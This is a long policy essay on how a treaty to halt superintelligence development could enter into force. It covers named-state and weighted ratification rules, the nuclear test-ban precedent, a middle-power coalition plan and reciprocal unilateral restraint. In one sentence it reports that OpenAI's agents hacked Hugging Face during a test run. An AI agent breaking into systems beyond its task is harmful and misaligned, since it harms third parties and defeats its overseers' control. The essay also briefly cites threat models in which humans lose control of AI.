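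Entry into force is the least developed part of these proposals. The book's draft treaty gives parties 120 days after it takes effect to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, but none of its fifteen articles specifies how many states must ratify first, or which ones. The book presents the draft as an illustration whose details governments would negotiate.

If a treaty has no rule for when it enters into force, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties delays it until every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. If 150 states negotiated a superintelligence treaty without such a rule, any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

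ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2023), proposed almost the opposite in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, even if neither was a great power.

This would be a burden on the first members. Read literally, the treaty would forbid them to develop, possess or use AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exception for existing models. If Iceland joined before the United States and China, Icelanders would lose access to the best AI systems while American and Chinese companies went on building better ones. Parties could leave with six months' notice, but few governments seem likely to volunteer to go first. Miotti also leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations, so early members would have obligations before they had a shared way to check compliance.

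Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of a treaty without great powers, because in practice their council could not function without both the United States and China.

### Three rules and a worked example

Drafters have three main ways to set the conditions for entry into force. A plain count requires a certain number of states to ratify, no matter which ones. A weighted count requires the ratifying states to hold a certain share of a quantity such as emissions or computing capacity. A named-state condition requires ratification by particular states listed in the treaty.

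Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China has 15 percent and all other states have 10 percent. If the treaty required only that fifty states ratify, it could enter into force while covering almost no compute, because those fifty might not include the United States, China or any other state with large data centres.

Under a weighted count, the United States has 75 percent of the total and China has 15 percent. Any threshold above 25 percent therefore requires US ratification, while only a threshold above 85 percent requires China's. At a 60 percent threshold, the United States could bring the treaty into force by itself, so a weighted rule also needs a minimum number of parties, as in the Paris Agreement.

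To require both great powers without depending on any other state, the drafters would need a threshold above 85 percent and no higher than 90 percent, the two countries' combined share. This range exists only because China's assumed share is larger than that of all the other states together. In the customs-based estimate for October 2026, shown in the last column below, China's share is the smaller of the two, so no such range exists.

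| Weighted threshold | Shares of 75, 15 and 10 percent | Shares of 72, 10 and 18 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is necessary above | 25% | 28% |
| China is necessary above | 85% | 90% |
| The United States and China are sufficient up to | 90% | 82% |

With the newer shares, any threshold that requires both great powers also requires other states. A threshold of 86 percent would have made China indispensable under the first set of shares, but the treaty could start without China under the newer ones. If the treaty counted chips by owner instead of location, China's share would be about 5 percent, and its ratification would be necessary only with a threshold above 95 percent.

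The negotiators of the Paris Agreement faced a similar problem with changing emissions and fixed the figures at the date of adoption. An AI treaty could do the same, but the figures would be rough because many data centres are undisclosed. Governments would also have reason to argue for whichever counting method suited them. If the aim is to require ratification by the United States and China, naming them is more reliable than a weighted threshold. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a weighted threshold and entered into force without the United States. A weighted count makes more sense when the aim is to cover most of the world's compute and no single country's ratification is essential.

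### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The treaty that bans all nuclear explosions is the standard example of the risk in requiring too many named states to ratify before a treaty takes effect. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. India had blocked the text, partly because it made India's own ratification a condition for entry into force. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

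An annex lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The treaty takes effect only after all 44 ratify, however many other states do. The reasoning was that a ban without the states most able to build nuclear weapons would achieve little. The rule also gave each of the 44 the power to stop the treaty, including states that had already said they would not join.

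When Tonga ratified the treaty in July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). But nine of the 44 listed states were not among the 179, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

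The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, by 51 to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and worried about keeping the American arsenal reliable without testing. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification 23 years later, with the United States still outside the treaty. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that Moscow did so to match the status of the United States, which had declared under the first Trump administration that it would not seek to ratify. A long wait for the last ratifications therefore gives states that ratified early more time to change their minds. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events justified its withdrawal.

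The treaty nevertheless has a working organisation, a preparatory commission that its signatories set up in Vienna. The commission has built a worldwide network to detect the shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities are running, according to Kommersant. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the system as more effective than the negotiators had envisioned.

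Countries have also mostly stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions after 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed, have conducted all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature. The signatories have followed the norm even though the treaty has never formally bound them.

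States cannot yet inspect a suspicious site at short notice, because that right begins only when the treaty enters into force. In 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive, and China denies testing. An inspection soon after the event might have settled the question. Instead, President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". The Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that his administration had taken no active steps to do so in the first eight months of the year, but the group believed that the White House was still considering a resumption. Russia has said it would respond to an American test with proportionate measures, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026).

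The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding shortages also threaten the monitoring system.

An AI treaty stuck in the same position would probably do worse, because it would lose more of its monitoring if inspections had to wait. Foreign seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion without the tester's permission, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Although satellites can find large data centres, finding out what their chips are doing probably requires access to the site or the owner's cooperation.

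A voluntary halt to AI training would also be harder to maintain than the one on nuclear testing. By 1996 the United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests and learned a great deal from them, so one more was worth relatively little. An AI developer can expect a better product, and perhaps a decisive advantage, from its next training run. Thirty years of restraint on nuclear testing is encouraging evidence about norms, but it comes from a case where the most advanced states gave up relatively little by stopping.

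### A low threshold can also take years

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, set a much easier condition for its convention on AI to enter into force. It will do so three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The convention requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit frontier training and has a broad exception for national security.

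The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force two years later. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed twenty states and the European Union as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The EU's ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU member states belong to the Council, but none is listed separately in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen other members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine. A superintelligence treaty that simply counted ratifications would need to specify whether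 the EU counts as one party or 27.

The test-ban treaty has 179 ratifications but cannot enter into force, while the AI convention needs only five and has one. Demanding conditions can block a treaty, but legislatures can still be slow to ratify when the conditions are easy. The convention requires fairly little of its parties, and a treaty that shut down frontier training would probably meet more opposition in national parliaments. Supporters who want a halt within a couple of years should worry about ratification procedures as well as the list of required states.

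### Whether to name the United States and China

A named-state condition protects a government from being bound by the treaty while its main rival is not. If both the United States and China must ratify, the US Senate can consent first without putting American companies at a disadvantage, because the limits won't apply until China ratifies too. China has the same assurance. A government that prefers a joint halt to a race, but prefers a race to stopping alone, can then ratify at little risk. Without the condition, each government might wait for the other to ratify, even if both wanted the treaty.

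Requiring named states to ratify before the treaty takes effect also protects smaller states. If a set number of ratifications from any states were enough, Brazil or Canada might restrict its own AI industry and discover years later that neither great power would join. The requirement ensures that smaller states accept these restrictions only in return for a halt that covers most frontier development.

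The drawback is that either named state can block the treaty for everyone, or demand concessions in return for ratifying. This risk grows quickly with the length of the list. If each listed state independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, a treaty that named two states would have about a 90 percent chance of starting, and one that named 44 would have about a 10 percent chance. Real decisions are linked. Pakistan, for example, is unlikely to ratify the test ban before India. But the calculation shows why a treaty can fail to start even when most of the listed states are willing to ratify.

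The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model than the test ban for requiring named states to ratify. It required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus forty other states, and took effect within two years of opening for signature. The three named states had all supported the treaty from the start, whereas India objected to the equivalent clause in the test ban before the text was adopted. Naming a state works when that state already wants the treaty and needs assurance about the others, but it does not make an unwilling state want to join.

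For the same reason, the named-state condition is not the main cause of the test ban's current problems. If the negotiators had required only fifty ratifications, the treaty would have been in force for years, but the United States and China could still have stayed out, and inspectors would then have had no right to enter Lop Nur without China's consent. The condition would do more harm if the United States and China both ratified and North Korea alone refused, because it would then deny inspections to states that had agreed to them.

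If a superintelligence treaty lists states that must ratify before it takes effect, the most defensible list seems to be the United States and China alone. These two account for most frontier development, and adding Britain, France or Russia would create more possible vetoes while covering little extra compute. But if either Washington or Beijing is firmly opposed, even this short list prevents the other states from starting. A state that expects such opposition will prefer to require only a set number of ratifications, from any states, provided that the early obligations are light enough to accept without the great powers.

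The two governments could get much of the same protection without a clause by completing their domestic procedures and then depositing their ratifications on the same day, as they did when they joined the Paris Agreement. The treaty could then take effect after a set number of ratifications, whichever states they came from, which would let other states begin earlier. But each great power would have to trust the other to deposit its ratification as agreed.

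### Ways to avoid an indefinite wait

States can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. For an AI treaty, they could start by registering chips, training inspectors and testing verification equipment. The training ceiling is less suitable because, under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a state can stop applying a treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. It could then resume large training runs without the twelve-month notice in the book's draft.

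Governments can also agree on inspections outside a stalled treaty. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another observe experiments at their former test sites with radiation detectors. According to the Arms Control Association, non-governmental experts had proposed similar confidence-building measures in 2005, but some states dismissed the idea as premature. Two decades later, the sites are the subject of accusations that such visits might have answered. AI negotiators would be wise to arrange trial inspections while relations are tolerable.

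A waiver deals more directly with a state that has not ratified. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, could originally enter into force only after every state in the region had ratified it and other conditions were met. But any ratifying state could waive these conditions for itself, and the treaty entered into force in 1969 among the states that did. Brazil had ratified in 1968 but did not waive the conditions until 1994. Cuba, the last state to join, ratified only in 2002, so without the waiver the whole region would have waited more than thirty years.

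The test-ban treaty has no such provision. Its ratifying states can hold conferences to encourage the remaining states to ratify, but cannot use these conferences to remove a state from the list of required ratifiers. An AI treaty could require the United States and China to ratify before it takes effect, while letting other states waive that condition for themselves. No state would then have to stop before both great powers did, but those willing to take the risk could. Letting a majority of ratifying states waive the condition for everyone would be less fair to a government that had ratified on the understanding that it would not be bound alone.

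Drafters could also separate the treaty's institutions from its limits. The If Anyone Builds It draft says that several treaties would probably cover what it puts into one, and notes that the IAEA was founded more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties. Fifty ratifications might be enough to create an AI inspectorate and a chip register, while the ban on large training runs would wait until the United States and China ratified.

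A single treaty could have the same effect if its most demanding duties were conditional. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty. Drafters could make participation by both great powers one of the conditions. States could then join early without being the only ones to give up frontier training, but the treaty would not slow the leading developers until the United States and China joined. Until then, even an inspectorate with fifty members would mostly be preparing for later work, because it would have no access to American or Chinese data centres.

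## The case for other states starting without Washington and Beijing

Supporters of a coalition-first sequence want willing states to act before the United States and China join. They think middle powers, the other states with economic or technological weight, should accept limits among themselves and then put any state that stays outside at a disadvantage.

The argument for starting without the United States and China begins with how badly an AI race could end for other states. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier study by the group behind the most detailed coalition plan, predicts one of three outcomes if AI comes to automate AI research: one power gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, humans lose control of AI, or a power that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader. A middle power has little chance of winning such a race and cannot stop it alone.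 It can side with a great power and hope for the best, which the study calls the "Vassal's Wager".

The wager succeeds only if the great power wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. If each of these conditions had a 70 percent chance of being met once those before it had been met, the wager would succeed about a quarter of the time. The argument is weaker if AI progress levels off, and the study's conclusions about that case are much less certain.

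Middle powers experienced this dependence in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts how Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. It later lifted the order, but allied governments had seen how quickly they could lose access.

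### How the coalition would grow

The most detailed coalition plan comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI (the group behind *A Narrow Path*). For verification, it would rely on an existing design, such as Articles IV to IX of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which cover training limits, chips and restricted research. The plan adds a way to press other states into accepting such a design.

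The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, states could show they were willing to take part without paying for sanctions too weak to work or angering a great power while they had little leverage.

Once the agreement was in force, members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. States that pursued dangerous AI research outside the verification system would face penalties fixed in advance, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against just one of them.

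In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. That claim has a weak legal basis, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a coalition cannot widen that rule for states that haven't agreed to it.

Each new member would remove a market and a supplier from the states outside, so staying out would become harder as the coalition grew. Eventually, either great power could seriously harm the other by joining first, and the plan's proponents hope that the two would then compete to join instead of competing to build superintelligence. China seems more likely to move first, because it is behind and would give up less by stopping. But it would have to open its data centres to inspectors from a group full of American allies. The proponents also accept that the plan depends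 on timing, because a government that believed superintelligence was close might endure even complete isolation for a chance at total victory.

The population condition is the hard one to meet. The European Union and Britain produce just over a fifth of the world's output, but even with Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia they have less than a tenth of its people. India alone has about 18 percent. The EU and India could therefore bring the agreement into force by themselves, while a coalition without India would need nearly every rich democracy plus several countries the size of Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.

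Neither condition concerns chips. An agreement between the EU and India would cover ASML but none of the factories that make Nvidia's chips or their memory. It could start with a huge market but little control over hardware. Drafters could add a condition about chip-making capacity, though that would give Taiwan, and perhaps South Korea, something close to a veto.

An earlier proposal, made by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in 2023, offered members more in return. A Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development and share the benefits of the consortium's work. The proposal did not address whether this was politically feasible. The coalition plan tries to address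 feasibility, but it aims to prevent superintelligence rather than build it jointly, so its members would have no comparable benefits to share.

Miotti, who founded ControlAI, still wants the United States to lead. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he urged it to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement. The coalition plan seems to be a way to begin if Washington refuses.

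### What governments and legislators have asked for

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew much of the current attention to middle-power cooperation with a speech at Davos in January 2026. In June, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa and called for a middle-power coalition on AI safety, possibly led by Canada. One adviser there said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition with more bargaining power. In September, Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

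The same month, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that every country should go further and bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, similarly said in a message to a UN summit in Barbados in November that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter markets. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

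Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The compact would cover human control, transparency and independent verification of safeguards, but Burnham warned that waiting for the summit would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

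These calls show that many governments are worried, but they fall well short of a coalition treaty to halt frontier AI. Burnham's compact would go to a group that includes the United States and China, and the UN secretary-general's proposed framework to every member state. Macron's condition on market access comes closest to the coalition plan. More than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

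Much of the advice that middle powers receive would lead them away from a coalition to halt superintelligence. ECFR's *Capability club* recommends that they pool money and talent to develop frontier AI themselves. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States beat China and use America's need for them as leverage. Chatham House describes a similar option, in which a state commits fully to one great power's technology in exchange for guaranteed access and security. A government persuaded by any of this would want to use its leverage for its own benefit, whereas the coalition would ask it to use that leverage to stop the technology.

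### What members could offer or withhold

The plan's strongest assets would be TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and the memory makers in South Korea, because the chip industry cannot replace them. Japan supplies many of the specialised chemicals and machines that chip factories use. To constrain the hardware supply, the coalition would need at least one of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and preferably all three. It would also need Japan, to stop others from rebuilding the production steps the coalition withheld.

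However, this leverage works mainly against the United States. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and export controls already restrict the advanced chips and memory that Chinese companies can buy. A new embargo on both great powers would therefore take more from American companies than from Chinese ones. It might also help China catch up, in which case Washington would see its own allies helping its main rival.

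The EU and India could contribute leverage by restricting American AI services in their markets. This too would require a sacrifice, since they would give up some of the models that their governments were alarmed to lose in June 2026. Winter-Levy also values supply-chain leverage, but as a way to keep access to the best models.

Canada could offer or refuse sites for data centres. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* lists the country's clean power, abundant land and cold climate as advantages. But developers can build elsewhere, so a refusal would probably delay a project rather than stop it.

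Talent is a more promising contribution. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* puts the American and Chinese share of top AI researchers at nearly 70 percent, which leaves about 30 percent elsewhere. Members could also hire people away from frontier companies. An advocate at the Ottawa meeting reported that many employees of these companies were very worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to act. Canada and Germany have announced up to $300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to try to develop a safer kind of AI.

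A coalition with enough votes in the UN General Assembly could adopt a treaty text over American or Chinese objections, as the Assembly did with the nuclear test ban treaty over India's. Britain or France could veto a Security Council resolution against the coalition, but the United States or China could veto any resolution that supported it.

### Whether the chip-producing states are free to join

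No American alliance forbids its members from signing an AI treaty, but it is less clear how Washington would respond if an ally used the treaty against American companies. Most NATO members joined the 1997 landmine ban without the United States, but none has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which conflicts with the alliance's reliance on nuclear deterrence. The Trump administration treats AI leadership as a security priority, so it would probably see a chip embargo as a similar challenge to its core interests.

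An ally that joined a treaty without Washington might lose American protection. The United States suspended its security commitment to New Zealand in 1986, after New Zealand's government refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. New Zealand kept the policy and suffered no great harm, but it had no hostile neighbour.

South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North Korea and hosts about 28,500 American troops. Japan hosts about twice as many and depends on the United States to deter both North Korea and China. Either could support a treaty that Washington tolerated, but joining an embargo that it opposed would be a serious risk. South Korea has also faced pressure from China, which restricted tourism and squeezed Korean businesses after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system.

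Taiwan has the most leverage but is the least free to use it. It has no defence treaty with the United States, only an American law that provides for arms sales and leaves open whether American forces would fight. Its importance to the American chip supply is one reason for Washington to protect it, and a chip embargo would remove that reason. Taiwan's disputed statehood is an easier obstacle to overcome. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and a coalition built around trade rules could admit it in the same way, at least until China wanted to join.

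The Netherlands is probably the freest of the four, because it has no threatening neighbour and the EU could retaliate on its behalf. But it has often followed Washington on chips. In 2019, after American lobbying, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML also makes part of its EUV light source in California, which gives American regulators some control over the machines. China has leverage too. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

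These constraints could loosen if American guarantees became less credible, since an ally that no longer expects protection has less to lose. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* describes growing defence cooperation in Europe and doubts about American reliability, but adds that most middle powers still depend on Washington for weapons development, intelligence and troop coordination. So for the next few years, a coalition opposing the United States could perhaps recruit the Netherlands but should not count on the three Asian states.

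### A treaty kept ready for a crisis

A coalition might be useful even if it could never force a great power to stop. An accident or near miss could suddenly change opinion in Washington or Beijing, and political attention after a crisis may not last as long as a treaty negotiation. If other states had already agreed on definitions, trained inspectors and created a secretariat, a great power could join within weeks. It could also see how inspections had worked before accepting them.

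Nuclear safety provides some support for this argument. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and on 26 September governments adopted two conventions, on early warning of nuclear accidents and on emergency assistance. The Soviet Union and the United States signed both that day. The drafters could work quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985. But governments were agreeing only to share information and help one another, which is far easier than shutting down an industry.

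Syria's entry into the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, because Syria had to give up weapons. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. Syria joined the convention less than a month later, and its declared chemicals had left the country by the following June. Nobody could have negotiated the convention or trained its inspectors in that time. However, Syria was a weak state under threat of American air strikes, and Russia and the United States had agreed on the terms. Syria also secretly kept some of its weapons. The existing treaty helped great powers bring in a weaker state, so the case doesn't show that other states could use one to bring in a great power.

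Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this argument for AI. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test run, about eight months after MIRI had published its draft agreement. President Trump nevertheless rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and the agreement he had leading executives sign in September focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. This suggests that a text alone achieves little, but it does not refute the argument, because a nonprofit's draft is a much weaker offer than a working treaty.

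Americans disagree about superintelligence, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that lawmakers proposed a permanent ban in September. A ready treaty would be most useful if politicians like these gained power.

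In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that even a crisis would be enough, and sees no way that an American government would let other countries dictate what it does on AI. He is probably right about the rules on who decides. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over the veto, and the United States and China would likely insist on rewriting any council they had not designed. They would have less reason to discard a tested method for counting chips. A coalition that wanted its work to survive should therefore put most of its effort into the technical annexes.

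It should also define its limits by numbers rather than by the word "superintelligence". Washington has been pressing its partners to call all AI "super intelligence", and a September 2026 executive order defines the term that way. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that a word covering all AI can no longer mark a threshold for closer checks. In October, the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead in a statement.

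### Few projects to stop, and costs that come early

The simplest objection to starting without the great powers is that members would have little AI development to halt. According to ECFR, the United States and China released 73 leading AI models in 2024, and all other countries together released 13. Even if all the other countries had fully observed a halt, it would have affected about 15 percent of that year's models, and probably a smaller share of the most advanced ones.

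Members would have to start paying for monitoring immediately. MIRI notes that monitoring states outside an agreement is most expensive at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the work. The burden would be greatest for smaller countries, because the cost is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. MIRI's solution is for major economies, including the United States and China, to join early and do much of the initial monitoring. A coalition that starts without those two countries cannot count on their help.

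Retaliation could cost more than monitoring. At the plan's threshold, the coalition might have only 20 percent of the world's output, while the United States and China have more than 40 percent. Washington could also pressure members one at a time, and it could offer the most to the states whose departure would hurt the coalition most. It might, for example, guarantee the Netherlands access to the best American models in return for leaving. Leicht argues that the plan has no off-ramps and gives every member large rewards for defecting.

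The plan's defenders have suggested heavy penalties for members that leave. These might hold a coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. A better answer may be a mutual promise to respond together when a great power puts economic pressure on one member. The defenders concede that neither would be enough unless leaders were deeply convinced that superintelligence endangered their countries. A leader who thought the likely alternative was extinction, or permanent rule by one great power, would be hard to bribe. Few governments have said anything to suggest they believe this.

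Leicht also expects the campaign to do harm. Safety advocates in the United States are already accused of wanting to import European rules, and an open attempt to constrain American companies from abroad would strengthen that accusation. He would rather middle powers prepared for AI misuse and AI's economic effects. But he accepts that states in the chip supply chain have leverage, and he warns that they might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly for them, even though he considers this economically suicidal.

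### What a coalition could do alone

Verification research does not need American or Chinese consent. The Associated Press reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives $10 million. Members could also practise inspections on their own territory. American cloud companies own some of the data centres outside the United States and China, so inspectors could learn to check the same kinds of chips that a wider treaty would cover.

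If the two great powers later wanted a deal but did not trust each other's inspectors, experienced third countries could help. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can mediate and certify when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea have led international consultations on military AI, which produced declarations on human control. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes these efforts as mostly disjointed and reactive, so a permanent secretariat might improve on them.

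A coalition could also draft a treaty and take a shared position in negotiations. Bello wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand information about the most capable models, which companies often don't release. Companies can easily refuse a government that asks alone. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 Anthropic declined for the first time to give the British institute access to its latest model.

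The coalition could not inspect data centres in the United States or China, or confirm that either country had stopped a training run. Its members also could not halt most frontier development by limiting themselves. They could affect it only by withholding hardware or access to their markets, which would require the help of the chip-producing states that have the most to lose by angering Washington.

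## The case for restraint by each side before any treaty

A government can limit itself first, invite its rival to match it, and negotiate later. This approach, called reciprocal unilateral restraint, needs no treaty text or Senate vote. But either the United States or China has to go first without knowing whether the other will follow.

### Osgood's proposal

The idea comes from the American psychologist Charles Osgood, who set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction," he told a disarmament meeting at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought that a move to reduce tension could likewise lead the other side to respond in kind.

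The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes a sequence in which one side first takes a conciliatory step small enough not to endanger itself but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. If not, the first side can reverse its initial step without losing much.

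Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the first side should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite a response. It should choose steps in different fields, such as trade, science and weapons. It should continue for a considerable time even without a response, but take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

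Restraint before a treaty can work only if the rival can see the step and the government taking it can reverse it and withstand the loss if the rival does not reciprocate. Suppose the government gains *g* if the rival reciprocates and loses *c* if it does not. If the chance of reciprocation is *p*, the step is worth taking when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when *p* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). A step that risks a loss of 1 for a gain of 4 needs more than a 20 percent chance of reciprocation, while one that risks a loss of 20 for a gain of 30 needs more than 40 percent. A distrustful government should therefore start with a small step, and if the rival reciprocates, the government has some reason to expect it to do so again.

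It is debatable how much small, reciprocated steps justify trusting a rival. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who favours GRIT, cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures that a rival who was trustworthy on small matters will stay so when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. A rival might even reciprocate small steps in order to draw out a major one. Osgood seems to have seen the problem, since the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more weight on protecting the first mover if the other side defects.

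### Two pauses in nuclear testing

Governments had tried something similar before Osgood's book appeared. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both went ahead with their planned tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union meanwhile resumed testing and set off two more explosions in the first days of November. Eisenhower kept to the suspension anyway, and for almost three years none of the three countries tested.

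This testing moratorium rested only on separate national statements. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, as a crisis over Berlin grew, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The Soviet Union announced this publicly on 30 August, two days before the first explosion. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

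The United States detected the Soviet tests and resumed its own testing underground on 15 September 1961. But it was not ready for a full series and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy complained that the country could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. An AI pause would have the same problem, because researchers at an idle company can leave, while a government secretly planning to resume can keep its teams together.

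Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, when he said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that treaty talks would soon begin in Moscow. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and negotiators agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August. The Belfer Center also credits the exchange with reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and front-line troops in Central Europe.

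Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing is the best example of GRIT working, but he gave up little. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, and the pause did not cover underground tests. The two sides had also arranged the Moscow talks before he spoke, so ordinary diplomacy deserves part of the credit. It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center says he was familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until shortly before Clinton St. Quarterly's article, and said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

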